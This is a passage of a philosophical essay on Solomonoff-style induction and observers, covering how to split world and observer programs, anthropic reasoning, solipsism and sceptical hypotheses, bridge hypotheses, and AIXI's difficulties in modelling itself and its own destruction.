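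### Printing the data and containing the data

Many arguments about observers in cosmology use a weaker test than Hutter's. They start with a prior over worlds and rule out only the worlds in which the observer does not exist. Schmidhuber does this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, in an example headed "In which universe am I?" Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the history *y* contains a particular observer, such as you, and 0 if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that you are in a universe *x* with *h*(*x*) = 1 is proportional to its prior probability *P*(*x*), regardless of how hard you are to find in *x*.

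Suppose the program for world A is 1,000 bits long, and locating you in that world takes another 100. The program for world B is only 900 bits, but locating you takes another 5,000. If a world only has to contain you, B is more probable than A by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If the programs have to output your data, the totals are 1,100 and 5,900 bits, and A is more probable by a factor of 2⁴⁸⁰⁰.

The counting string is the extreme version of B. Its program is tiny and the string contains every finite record, so it would rank above any theory of physics on a containment test. A run of digits in a list may not be an inhabitant of anything, but to exclude it for that reason, the function *h* needs a criterion for what counts as an inhabitant, and the formula doesn't include one.

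*Full non-indexical conditioning* is a containment rule that works better than one might expect. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* recommends conditioning on all your memories, but only on the fact that someone in the universe has them. In one example, you are a subject in an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20, and your three coin tosses come up heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting this result, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as probable as one. This factor is too low because you would get 20 if you took into account that the result was yours. Your full memories are so specific that the chance of anyone having them is tiny, and it is about 20 times as large with 20 subjects as with one. Conditioning on someone having those memories therefore gives the correct factor of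 20.

This works only if the memories are unlikely to occur. In a large enough universe, someone almost certainly has them, just as one of 20 subjects almost certainly gets heads, tails, tails. Every theory of such a universe predicts the evidence with a probability close to 1, so we can't use the evidence to choose between them.

Physicists have run into the same difficulty with models of a vast or infinite universe. *The Xerographic Distribution* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2010) considers a deterministic theory *T* that predicts several copies of all the data humanity has, each with a different future. *T* determines what will happen to every copy, but we can't use it alone to predict what we will see next because it doesn't specify which copy is ours. The paper therefore pairs *T* with a "xerographic distribution" ξ, which gives each copy a probability of being ours. Only the pair makes predictions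 that we can test. This is very close to Hutter's pair, with *T* corresponding to *q* and ξ to the part of *s* that concerns location.

The two proposals differ in how they constrain the second part. Srednicki and Hartle regard ξ as a further assumption to be tested along with *T*, so if a pair fails, either *T* or ξ may be wrong. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) points out that they also treat *T* and ξ as independent, which allows several distributions to compete for the same theory. For example, one could choose ξ to exclude Boltzmann brains, observers whose memories arise from random fluctuations.

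Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) object in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that this freedom would make science nearly impossible. If a theory makes our data extremely improbable, but the universe is large enough for the data to occur once, we can rescue the theory by assuming that we are the rare observers who see them. They also reject using only what we know for certain, namely that our data exist at least once. They note that experimenters publish error bars at 68 or 95 per cent confidence, never "error bars of certainty".

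Azhar and colleagues' own rule is to reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers, in all the universes the theory allows, who believe exactly what you believe now. A universe therefore counts for more if it contains more such observers. Suppose a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two, one of whom is about to have one. In 300 universes drawn from this theory, we would expect 500 such observers, 300 of them about to have a heart attack, so under this rule your risk is 60 per cent. If we instead weighted the universes only by their probabilities, and split the second universe's weight evenly between its two observers, your risk would be two thirds.

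Counting the length of the observer program partly answers their objection. They compare the special pleading to a case in which a million people each toss a coin 20 times. Someone will probably get 20 heads, but nobody should expect to be that person. Suppose a world program prints everyone's tosses and an observer program picks out the person with 20 heads. Specifying that person's position in the list takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Recording 20 heads as the output of a fair coin also takes 20 bits, so including a million other people doesn't make the description shorter. You can still assume that you are exceptional, but the assumption adds about 20 bits either way.

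Picking one of *N* copies by its number generally takes about log₂ *N* bits, which gives that copy a weight of about 1/*N*, the same as choosing at random. The match isn't exact, because a copy with an unusually short address gets more weight.

### Where to draw the line

So far, *q* has stood for the world and *s* for the observer. But the selection rule depends only on their total length, and the same total can be divided between them in many ways. In the heliocentric example, the conversion from orbits to positions in the sky was part of *s*. If we move it into *q*, the world program prints the sky as seen from Earth and the observer program just reads it. The "world" is then centred on us, although the predictions are the same and the total length is almost unchanged.

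Physical constants and chance events can also belong to either the world program or our address, depending on how much exists. String theory needs a choice of how its extra dimensions are folded up. That choice is part of the world program if only one exists in nature, and part of our address if every choice exists in some universe. Likewise, the random outcomes of quantum events are facts about the world if there is one world, and facts about our location if Schmidhuber's machine runs every outcome. Either way, the observer has the same number of bits to account for.

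We can move the split to either extreme. Let *p* be any single program that prints the observation string. We can call *p* the world program and use an observer program that copies its output, so that the world consists of one person's data. Or we can leave the world program empty and call *p* the observer program. Conversely, any pair of a world program *q* and an observer program *s* becomes a single program once we add a fixed instruction to run *q* and feed the result to *s*. If every program marks its own end, each of these conversions adds at most a constant to the total length. The smallest total length for a pair is therefore the description length of the observation string, up to a constant, and an observer who knows only this number can't tell how much of it belongs to the world program.

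Information theorists have met a similar problem when trying to separate structure from noise. *Meaningful Information* explains that the shortest description of a string can always have two parts, a Turing machine and the program it runs. Many researchers have hoped to measure the structure in a string, which some call its sophistication, by the size of the machine. They choose the smallest machine among all the two-part descriptions whose length is within a constant of the shortest.

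*The problem of Sophistication*, by Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, explains why this fails. On some choices of universal machine, the selected first part is always another universal machine, which has a fixed size and leaves everything of interest in the second part. On others, the first part contains the entire string. Excluding universal machines doesn't help, because one modified to stop after an extremely long time will do almost as well. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) concludes that it may be impossible to measure this quantity objectively. Separating world from observer is different from separating structure from noise, but it has the same difficulty, because in both cases the boundary depends on a small constant that varies with the choice of machine.

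The good reasons for dividing the program in the usual place come from outside the selection rule. The most practical is that many observers can share one world program. To predict what seven billion people will see, we can write the laws of physics once and add an address and a description of the senses for each person, whereas separate programs would each have to repeat the physics. This is a reason to put into *q* whatever stays the same when we change observers. But the argument depends on there being other observers with strings of their own, and any one observer's data include only what others appear to say and do.

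Hutter assumes an objective world and an observer that is a computable process within it, rather than trying to derive the division from the data alone. Yet he remarks that one "might even try to argue" that a non-trivial *q* in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. That argument would require the pair to beat the alternative in which *q* is empty and *s* does everything, but it can do so by at most a constant.

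## Whether the best program describes an external world

Hutter's suggested argument for an objective reality assumes that a successful program's inner workings, not just its output, are a guide to what exists. Philosophers argued about a similar assumption long before anyone wrote hypotheses as programs. They asked whether talk about a table is about anything more than what people would see and feel if they went near it.

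### Building a world out of experience

Phenomenalists think physical reality is nothing more than a potential for conscious experience. Michael Pelczar's guide to the subject on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, traces the position to John Stuart Mill in 1865 and divides it into two claims. The first is that every physical fact follows logically from conditional statements about experience, such as "if I had the experience of opening the drawer, I would have the experience of seeing a spoon". The second is that nothing else, whether God or matter, has to exist to make those statements true. Berkeley would have disagreed about God, whom he relied on to keep unperceived things in existence.

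The main objection is that these conditionals can't avoid mentioning physical objects. A white wall looks white only if the light is white and the observer's eyes are working, so "if I looked at the wall, I would see white" can be false even when the wall is white. To repair the statement, we have to mention the light and the eyes, which are physical things that also need translating. Roderick Chisholm raised this problem in 1948. J. L. Mackie objected in 1969 that, if nothing makes the conditionals true, their truth guarantees only a convincing appearance of a physical world.

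Chisholm's objection doesn't apply to a program that prints an observation string, because the program doesn't have to translate statements about objects into statements about observations. In a simulated room, the wall, the lamp and the eye can together produce the right bits, though none of them is equivalent to a set of bits. Mackie's objection is harder to answer, since a program could print every bit correctly even if there were only the appearance of a room.

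Rudolf Carnap made the first detailed attempt to construct the world from experience in 1928, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, he began with "elementary experiences", each of which is everything that one person experiences at one moment. He connected them by a single relation, that of remembering an earlier experience as similar in some respect to a later one. By grouping similar experiences he defined qualities, such as a shade of blue, and by grouping qualities he defined the senses. He picked out vision as the only sense with five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. (Nelson Goodman later noticed that this definition doesn't work, because the standard mathematical notion of dimension gives zero for any finite set.)

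Carnap got from the visual field to physical space by projecting colours outwards along lines of sight onto the points of a four-dimensional space-time. Many ways of assigning colours to points fit the same experiences, and he preferred those in which colours change and move as slowly as possible. He also filled in the colours of unseen points where continuity required it. In 1951, W. V. Quine summed up the plan as a search for "the laziest world compatible with our experience", a description that nearly fits the search for a shortest program.

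Quine objected that Carnap had promised definitions but didn't provide them. Carnap's rules help us decide whether a colour is at a certain point, and revise the decision as experience grows. But they don't let us replace "is at" with words about experience, so they don't reduce objects to sensations. Quine still thought the rules were a good, if oversimplified, picture of what scientists do.

The same is true of a world program. Its memory may contain a number for the temperature at the centre of the Sun. The search for short programs gives us a reason to include this number and to change it when new data arrive, but no pattern of bits in the observation string defines it. So when Hutter treats tables and other people as constructions out of the string, he can't mean that we could translate statements about tables into statements about bits. The number is an addition to the data, and we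 need some other way to decide whether it describes anything.

### Programs that never disagree

Two programs that print the same string for ever always keep their original odds:

weight of *p*₁ / weight of *p*₂ = 2^(length of *p*₂ − length of *p*₁).

We can apply this to a case from Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. Someone shines a light towards an empty region between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, each photon eventually gets so far away that it can never again affect the person who sent it. According to ordinary physics, the photon continues to exist. A rival theory could agree with ordinary physics about everything else but have the photon vanish as it passes out of reach.

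Let *W* be a program for ordinary physics together with an observer program. A rival program adds a routine that checks at every step whether a signal from each object could still reach the observer, and erases the object if it couldn't. If the routine takes 30 bits, the odds in favour of *W* are 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to 1. Thirty bits is very short for a routine that has to find the observer and work out how far light can travel, so the real odds would probably be higher. Further observation would not change the odds, because both programs predict the same observations.

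The routine must not delete everything that is unobserved. If it deleted the cups whenever someone shut the cupboard, it would have to restore them, with the same chips and tea stains, when someone opened it again. It would have to store all that information in the meantime, so it is doubtful that it would have deleted the cups at all. An unseen object may also fall off a shelf and make a noise. The rival theory therefore matches our observations only if the routine deletes nothing that can still affect us. That rules out deleting the cups, but in an accelerating universe almost every galaxy eventually becomes unable to affect us.

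Keeping the photon does not lengthen the program, because description length counts a program's instructions and not the memory it uses. A billion more galaxies that obey the same equations need no more code. One commenter on the essay objects that a simulation also needs the starting positions of its particles, which are as much a part of the program as the laws. The commenter is right when the predictions depend on those positions, as Yudkowsky allows. When they don't, the program can read the positions from the random bits on the rest of its input tape. Each arrangement of distant particles then has a tiny weight, but all the arrangements lead to the same observations, and their weights add up to the full weight of the program.

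Yudkowsky distinguishes belief in the "implied invisible" from belief in the "additional invisible". We have evidence for the equations of physics, and they imply that a photon still exists after we can no longer observe it, so nobody has to believe in its survival as a separate fact. Believing that a monster had eaten the photon would add an event for which we have no evidence. This rule seems sensible, and it explains why someone can believe in unreachable galaxies without believing in undetectable ghosts.

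However, the figure of a billion to one applies only to one particular deletion rule. Other 30-bit additions might erase different things, or keep the photon but turn it green. There are up to 2³⁰ of them, each with about a billionth of the weight of *W*. If every addition marks its own end, the total weight of additions of all lengths can't exceed that of *W*, but it might come close. The formalism therefore counts heavily against any specific hidden irregularity, but much less heavily against there being some hidden irregularity.

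A worse problem is the choice of universal machine. We could build a machine on which the short code stands for physics with deletion, and keeping the photon takes 30 extra bits. The odds would then be a billion to one in favour of the photon's disappearance. More data usually makes up for a bad choice of machine, but it can't here, because the two programs always output the same observations. Anyone who cites odds in favour of the photon as a reason to believe in it has to defend the choice of machine directly, and we have no agreed way to do that.

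### Reading a program for its contents

Suppose we settle on a reasonable machine, and the shortest program we can find for our observations describes galaxies that obey a few laws. A realist concludes that the galaxies are probably there. Manuel (2009), a blogger, says he believes that he is made of atoms because this belief compresses a description of his perceptions, given his actions.

The forum essay *this territory does not exist* gives a radical version of the instrumentalist's answer. Its author is a verificationist, meaning he holds that a belief is meaningless unless it affects what we expect to experience. He claims that nothing is at issue between someone who says the photon still exists and someone who denies it, so he isn't claiming that it vanishes. He finds it ironic that Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, which is explicitly a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction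 also averages over many programs with different contents, so he thinks anyone who takes those contents seriously ought to believe in all of them.

The point about averaging is weak. A weather forecaster may average over fifty simulated storms without believing that there are fifty storms, because the average expresses uncertainty about which simulation is right. However, only a program's output affects its score. A program is also not a statement about the world, because nothing in its code determines what its variables represent. The same line could multiply a mass by an acceleration or a current by a voltage. Physics students learn what the letters in an equation stand for from a teacher or a textbook, but the shortest program for an observation string would have no labels. Someone would have to work out which parts of it, if any, represented galaxies.

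Treating every difference between programs as a difference about the world also leads to absurd results. Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics make the same predictions. If Hamilton's were five bits shorter, the formula would make it 32 times as probable, although few physicists think the two describe different worlds. In the essay *The Strong Occam's Razor*, the forum writer cousin_it raises this puzzle and asks whether the shorter of two equivalent theories can be "more true".

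One commenter distinguishes theories that agree on every observation made so far from theories that provably agree about every possible situation, and would use simplicity to choose only between theories that we can't prove agree so completely. Another commenter would treat two theories as the same only if they gave identical results for every possible observer. By that standard, the two forms of mechanics count as one theory and we can add their weights, but physics with the deletion rule is a different theory from physics without it, since someone travelling with the photon would notice the difference.

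This gives the answer most people would want. But it requires comparing what the two programs contain at places from which no signal can reach us, so we need to know which part of each program is the world. The selection rule doesn't specify that part, so the odds apply only to programs until the realist adds a way of interpreting them.

Probability theory alone settles some cases. "Odin created physics as we know it" can't be more probable than "physics as we know it", because it includes the same claim and adds another. This argument, which the essay credits to a commenter called shokwave, would hold under any prior and on any machine. It doesn't help with the photon, because "the laws hold everywhere" and "the laws hold except where nobody can check" contradict each other, and neither includes the other. To rank them, we need a prior that prefers uniform laws.

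Yudkowsky argues that beliefs of this kind can matter in practice. If we could send colonists to a supercluster so distant that they could never send a message back, we would have to consider whether they would go on living there or vanish on the way to decide whether the effort was worthwhile. *The Strong Occam's Razor* gives a crueller example, in which you can seal a person in a box where they will suffer for fifty years and send it beyond all possible contact. A theory on which the victim vanishes as the box closes makes the same predictions as ordinary physics. If you would still refuse to do it, you seem to think that ordinary physics, the simpler theory, is more likely to be true.

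As cousin_it admits, this argument moves from what we value to what is true, so it can't show that the victim remains in the box. I think it makes it hard to believe that the question is meaningless, but even that is only an appeal to how people think. The verificationist answers that altruism is hard to justify on any view. On his own view, he adds, caring about the person next door is no easier to justify than caring about the distant colonist, since no one else can observe the inner experience of either. This answer is consistent, but it makes his position much less attractive.

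Critics of the essay also argue that verificationism refutes itself, because the principle that only predictive beliefs are meaningful doesn't predict anything. One critic gives the example of a die that lands on six, seen by only one person, who then forgets it completely. It would be strange if "the die landed on six" had been meaningful and then became meaningless.

An instrumentalist can accept that the statement that the galaxies exist is meaningful, but still hold that successful predictions only give us evidence about further predictions. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes a related point about machine learning. Occam's razor is supposed to lead us to the truth, whereas a statistician may deliberately use a model known to be false because it predicts better. This can happen when the true model has too many unknown quantities to estimate from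 the available data.

Realists have long replied that an external world explains why prediction works at all. In the discussion of *this territory does not exist*, one commenter accepts this argument for realism in general but denies that a particular theory's success shows that its objects are real. That distinction seems right. A long, highly compressible string of observations is unlikely to arise by luck, because such strings are rare. So we have good reason to think that something regular produces it, but much weaker reason to think that this source resembles the contents of our best program.

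### Does the formalism imply solipsism?

The forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* claims that, under Solomonoff induction, "the probability that solipsism is not true is zero". It argues that the method gives all of its weight to one-dimensional sequences of states in which each state, except possibly the last, has exactly one successor. Such a world has room for only one stream of experience. The post also suggests that solipsists can expect an afterlife, because a sequence that ends takes a longer description than one that continues.

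The commenters reply that the post confuses a hypothesis with the sequence it predicts. A hypothesis might include laws of physics, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with a particular set of sense organs, but its prediction would still be a list of probabilities for the next bit. Another reply gives the example of a camera that is about to break. A hypothesis may describe a universe that lasts forever and also predict that the camera's data will soon stop. If the world were just the data, it would have to stop too. The probability of a larger world also cannot be zero, because infinitely many programs with large worlds fit any finite record and each has a positive weight.

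These replies are correct. In Levin's version of the machine, the output tape holds the observation string, while the work tape can hold anything, including other people. One-dimensional tapes are enough, because a row of symbols can encode a three-dimensional scene, as any film file does.

The author later added a note at the start of *Solomonoff's solipsism* limiting the argument to deterministic computing. In a comment, the author explains that a nondeterministic Turing machine, whose rules may permit several next steps, allows for "multi-dimensional sequences". This is the wrong restriction because, as another commenter points out, the two types of machine can compute the same functions. Whether a computation is deterministic has no bearing on whether the world contains other people.

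The author is still right that a larger reality containing the predicted sequence is an "extra add-on" that appears nowhere in Solomonoff's definition. The definition mentions programs and their outputs, and doesn't specify whether the contents of a work tape are real. But the fact that it doesn't mention other people doesn't mean they don't exist.

### When a large world is shorter than a small one

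We can still ask whether short programs tend to simulate an external world. The alternative is a program that compresses the observer's experience without simulating anything outside it.

Suppose ordinary video compression stores a camera's recording at 1,000,000 bits per second. A program that simulates the room can predict much of the recording, so it needs only 600,000 bits per second, for sensor noise and other chance events. However, it must also specify the laws of physics, the camera's location, how to read the sensor, and the historical accidents that determined what is in the room. If this takes 20 million bits more than the video compressor does, the simulation becomes the shorter description after 50 seconds, because it saves 400,000 bits per second.

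These figures are made up, but the comparison always has the same form. A large world plus an address is shorter once

length of the record > extra length of the world program / bits saved per observation.

For a very short record, the experience-only program is shorter. If the camera's lens cap is on and it records only random noise, that program stays shorter however long the record gets, because describing a world doesn't help to compress noise. The advantage of describing a large world comes from regularities that last a long time and are easier to describe as the behaviour of objects than as patterns in the data.

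In *Solipsism (was: Numbers)*, the programmer Hal Finney (2006) used a comparison of this kind to argue that solipsism is extremely improbable. He assumed that every possible program runs and contributes to our experience, with shorter programs contributing more. In a solipsist's universe, only one person is real, and the program must supply everything that person senses, perhaps from an enormous table. It must also compute the person's brain, which he thought would probably be simplest to do by simulating physics. A program that simulates the whole universe doesn't need the table. Finney guessed that solipsist universes might account for 1 in 2^(10²⁰) of our experiences.

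An exponent of 10²⁰ amounts to about 40 billion bits for every second of an eighty-year life. Even if the exponent is ten thousand times too large, the solipsist's share is still negligible. Christian Tarsney's *Average utilitarianism implies solipsistic egoism* shows why this could matter in ethics. If we ought to maximise average welfare, then a benefit to me raises the average by its full amount if I am the only person there is, and by a tiny fraction of that in a world of billions. So even a very small probability of solipsism could determine what I should do. With a probability as low as Finney's, the world would need roughly 10^(3 × 10¹⁹) people for this to happen.

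But a solipsist doesn't need the table of sensations that Finney's solipsist uses. They could use the realist's program, which simulates the entire universe and prints one person's experience, and maintain that the rest is only calculation. The solipsist and the realist would then have the same program, so its length couldn't favour either view. An idealist can take the same approach without denying that other observers exist. Müller's *Mind before matter* (2018), for instance, starts from observers' states and calls the rest of the computation "something like an 'external world'". Description length can be used to rule out a world made from a table of sensations, but not to decide what the shortest program represents.

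### Demons, vats and the Matrix

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers states the traditional argument for doubting the external world as follows. I can't know that an evil demon isn't producing all my experiences. If I can't know that, I can't know that I have hands. So I can't know that I have hands. Modern versions replace the demon with a computer. Chalmers's earlier essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics* defines the Matrix Hypothesis as the claim that I am, and always have been, in a computer simulation of a world. He accepts that there is no way to tell for sure from the inside.

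The program model lets us ask how likely the demon is, rather than whether we can rule it out with certainty. A program that prints my observations by way of a demon must specify both the demon and whatever makes the observations so regular. The shortest way to supply that regularity is probably to have the demon work through the laws of physics. The demon is then an addition to the physics, like the deletion routine, and a mind that could do this would surely take far more than 30 bits to specify. As with the photon, this supports ordinary physics only if we have already accepted the machine and the prior.

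A brain in a vat is harder to dismiss. If the program has to specify the vat separately, the vat adds as much length as the demon. But ordinary physics might produce a civilisation that builds such vats. The vat would then follow from laws we already accept, and a program could locate it with an address of a few hundred bits, much as it would locate an ordinary person. In Yudkowsky's terms, the vat would be an implied invisible. The demon's low odds therefore don't carry over to the vat. We would need to know how common such vats are and how often they produce an experience like ours. If 2ᵏ of them do, their combined weight offsets *k* bits of extra length.

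Manuel considers the possibility that someone could rearrange a long enough pattern, such as black and white flowers in a distant field, into a simulation of his atoms. He accepts that he couldn't tell the difference from the inside, but answers that this hypothesis doesn't explain anything. Measured in bits, it has the same defect as the counting string, because the observer program would have to contain all the information about his atoms.

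Chalmers grants the sceptic that we can't rule out being in a simulation, but denies that this threatens our knowledge that we have hands. He argues that if a simulation has the same causal structure as the world we believe in, then it contains hands and tables, which consist of computation at the most basic level. The program model suits this view quite well. The shortest program for a perfect simulation includes the laws of the simulated world, and that part may be identical to the program for an unsimulated world. What we have learned about the world's structure would then be true in both cases. A program that only listed our sensations would have no such part, so our beliefs about the world's structure would not describe anything in it.

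Grace Helton, in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, replies that this recovers much less than we hoped for. She argues that matching the structure of the world doesn't give us knowledge of other minds, even if we add functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Much of what we take ourselves to know depends on other minds, including most of what we know about religion, art and history. She therefore suggests that scepticism about the external world may be two problems that need separate solutions.

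Modelling observations as a program's output helps somewhat with her problem. Other people's brains affect what they say and do, so a program that left them out, unlike one that left out the photon, would change my observations. To avoid this, it would have to replace each brain with something that produced the same behaviour, and a table of a friend's remarks would soon be longer than the laws that already produce the friend. So on the usual assumptions about the prior, I have about as much reason to believe in my friend's neurons as in the far side of the Moon. This doesn't settle whether anyone has the experiences that would normally go with those neurons, since the program prints only my experiences.

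## Connecting the sensory stream to the body that receives it

Hutter estimates that locating an observer's body takes 111 bits, but this leaves out the body's senses. Suppose a world program simulates every atom in a room, including the atoms of a person looking at a tomato. Its output lists the atoms' positions and velocities, but no entry is "red". To predict what the person will see, we need a further rule that matches states of the atoms to sensory data. In the essay collection *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis when the observer treats it as a belief that evidence can change.

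### Cai and the coloured tiles

Bensinger's example is an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours and has to predict the next ones. With C for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta, the record so far is

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai assumes it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, grey or black, and its next shade depends only on the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai senses its four neighbours in a fixed order (south, west, north, east), so each group of four shades shows one moment.

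Under Hypothesis A, black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta in every direction. The physics is more complicated than this colour rule. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the exchange of grey and white. It makes up for the missing laws with an exception to the colour rule, under which a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

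Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they differ on what happened at the third moment, when Cai saw cyan to the north. Applying each set of laws once more also gives different predictions of what comes next.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | The same in every direction | Grey to the north looks cyan |
| Physics | Two laws, each with an exception | One law |
| Northern tile at the third moment | Black | Grey |
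| Grey tiles now | Top right corner | Both top corners |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

The tile to Cai's west will distinguish the two hypotheses, because under Hypothesis B it is about to swap shades with a grey tile in the top left corner. Hypothesis A has no grey tile in that corner.

A bridge hypothesis can therefore change what an observer should expect. But the observation tests the colour rule and the physics together. If Cai sees magenta to the west, it could give up A's colour rule, or keep the rule and look for different physical laws. Observations likewise test both parts of Srednicki and Hartle's pair, a theory and a distribution over copies, together.

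Before the next observation, Cai can only compare the total lengths, and Bensinger warns against allowing bridges too much complexity or too little. If bridges can be as complex as we like, the universe might be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the physical world will consist of objects shaped just like the observer's mental states. We have already met the first extreme as the counting string whose observer program contains all the science, and the second as the world that is nothing but one person's data. Bensinger doesn't give a measure of how complex a bridge may be. Adding the two lengths is one possible answer, although the total depends, as usual, on the universal machine.

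Bridges also have to cover more than the outward senses. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people had to open skulls and use microscopes before they could work out that they did their own thinking with the same kind of grey organ they saw in other people's heads. An artificial observer might have an inner sense of how much memory it is using, and would need a rule connecting that sense to its circuits. It would also need a rule connecting a decision to the movement that follows.

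Even a correct rule can become wrong when a robot's sensors change, so the robot should be able to revise it. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's camera with one that swaps red and green. If the rule is fixed, the robot can explain the new data only by supposing that every tomato turned green overnight. Treating the rule as a hypothesis lets the robot consider the much simpler explanation that its camera has changed.

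### Where is the predictor?

Bensinger calls a reasoner "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, if it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. His standard example is Solomonoff induction, which always links the world to experience in the same way, by treating whatever the program prints next as the next datum. He argues that the method can form hypotheses about the source of the data but not about how its own computation fits inside that source.

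The first part of this charge seems too strong to me. Different observer programs amount to rival bridge hypotheses, and the data favour some over others. We can write each of Cai's two hypotheses, and the hypothesis that someone has changed the robot's camera, as a world program combined with an observer program.

The method has no way to model the predictor itself. The universal prior is not computable, so none of the programs in the sum can simulate the predictor that does the summing. This limitation matters when the observer's computations change what the observer will later observe. It hardly matters for an observer who only watches, such as a weather forecaster, who can be left out of the model if the forecasts don't affect the weather.

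Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an observer that acts. In each cycle it performs an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and print percepts:

weight of some percepts, given some actions = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that print those percepts when they receive those actions.

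AIXI uses these weights to calculate the expected total reward of every possible plan, then takes the first action in the best one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic" and says they have to be larger than their environments.

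AIXI could still learn a lot about the machine it runs on. It might see the machine's shadow or reflection, or find a filing cabinet full of its own specifications. Bensinger argues that it would treat all this as facts about the game. No evidence could persuade AIXI that AIXI exists, because no program in its hypothesis class behaves as AIXI does.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, also falls outside its own hypotheses. It considers only programs up to a chosen length *l* and a chosen running time, but it is itself longer than *l*, and the computation it needs in each cycle grows in proportion to 2ˡ. When *l* is 1,000 bits, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. One could connect AIXItl's output to its own source code, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, as noted in the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*.

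### The anvil

Bensinger argues that a Solomonoff predictor can't foresee its own death. He illustrates this with a story he credits to Yudkowsky, in which AIXI is rewarded for scientific exploration and drops an anvil on its own head as an experiment. In the standard set-up, he says, every hypothesis has an endless data stream. Allowing programs to halt wouldn't help, because an instruction to halt takes extra bits and no past observation could favour it, so the shortest program that fits the data so far will always be one that continues.

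The claim about the standard set-up is wrong for Levin's version of the universal prior, which includes programs that print a record and then nothing more. The argument about length works for a program that prints 1 for ever, because a program that prints a thousand 1s and stops also has to specify the number and the stop. It fails for a program that simulates physics, finds a camera and prints whatever the camera's sensor sends. When an anvil crushes the camera, the sensor sends nothing and the printing stops without a halting instruction. The end of the data follows from laws that the program needs anyway, much as the survival of Yudkowsky's photon follows from ordinary physics, and making the data continue would take extra code.

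Bensinger's better argument is that a program whose output turns into garbage will be shorter than one whose output becomes blank. Suppose we write the bridge in two ways. One observer program prints the voltage at a certain place in the machine, and another prints the output of a working sensor. They agree for as long as the sensor works, but after the anvil lands, the first prints noise from the wreckage and the second prints nothing. The first may well be shorter, because it doesn't need a definition of "working". If it is ten bits shorter, the predictor will assign noise about 1,000 times the probability of silence, and nothing it observes before the anvil falls can change that ratio.

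Nobody has proved that the shorter bridge always has this form, and whether it does may depend on the universal machine. If it does have this form, the mistake might be serious, because an agent that expected noise would also expect random rewards, which could be better than the ones it was getting.

### Learning that one can break

In the discussion of Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), a commenter called V_V replies that an ordinary learner can deal with the anvil. "Destroys me" can mean putting the world into a state in which the agent will never again get much reward. If predicting the world requires a model of the agent's own body, a clever enough learner will acquire one. V_V adds that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries affect the mind. Hutter has defended AIXI in a similar way, arguing that most people in history believed in souls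 and mostly got along fine.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because people feel pain. A child can learn to avoid hammers without working out what one would do to its brain. People who can't feel pain injure themselves badly, even though they have a physical picture of their bodies. An engineer could give AIXI something like pain by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage. That would be a sensible precaution, but it would build in the answer that AIXI was supposed to infer.

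V_V also separates two problems that the anvil story combines: how to learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent, and how to plan when actions may change the agent. V_V doubts that the first problem has any general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. This seems right, and it weakens the anvil story as an argument against Cartesian reasoners in particular, because a learner that viewed itself as entirely physical could also kill itself with the first anvil it saw.

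Bensinger accepts that indirect methods might keep such an agent alive, but argues that reasoning as a physical being involves much more than knowing when one will die. For instance, an observer also needs to know whether a new processor would improve its thinking.

A variant of AIXI called "hardened AIXI" makes V_V's reply more precise. Wyeth (2025) credits the idea to himself and Hutter in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. If something interferes with ordinary AIXI's hardware and causes a foolish action, AIXI carries on as though someone else had briefly chosen its actions, and draws no conclusion about its own brain. Hardened AIXI ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen each time from its percepts alone. It can then notice that it chose to raise the robot's arm but saw the arm go down.

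If engineers tamper gently with the hardware before releasing the agent, it can learn which physical changes spoil which actions, and infer that an anvil would spoil all of them permanently. Wyeth has proved only that, under interference, the hardened agent does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were one of the environment's rules. The conclusion that it would leave the anvil alone is an informal inference from this result. The method also corrects the agent's behaviour without changing its picture of itself, since the agent still has no hypothesis in which its choices depend on its hardware.

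### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a representation of death already present in AIXI's mathematics. AIXI's weights form a semimeasure, like the universal prior, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

probability of death at this step = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts.

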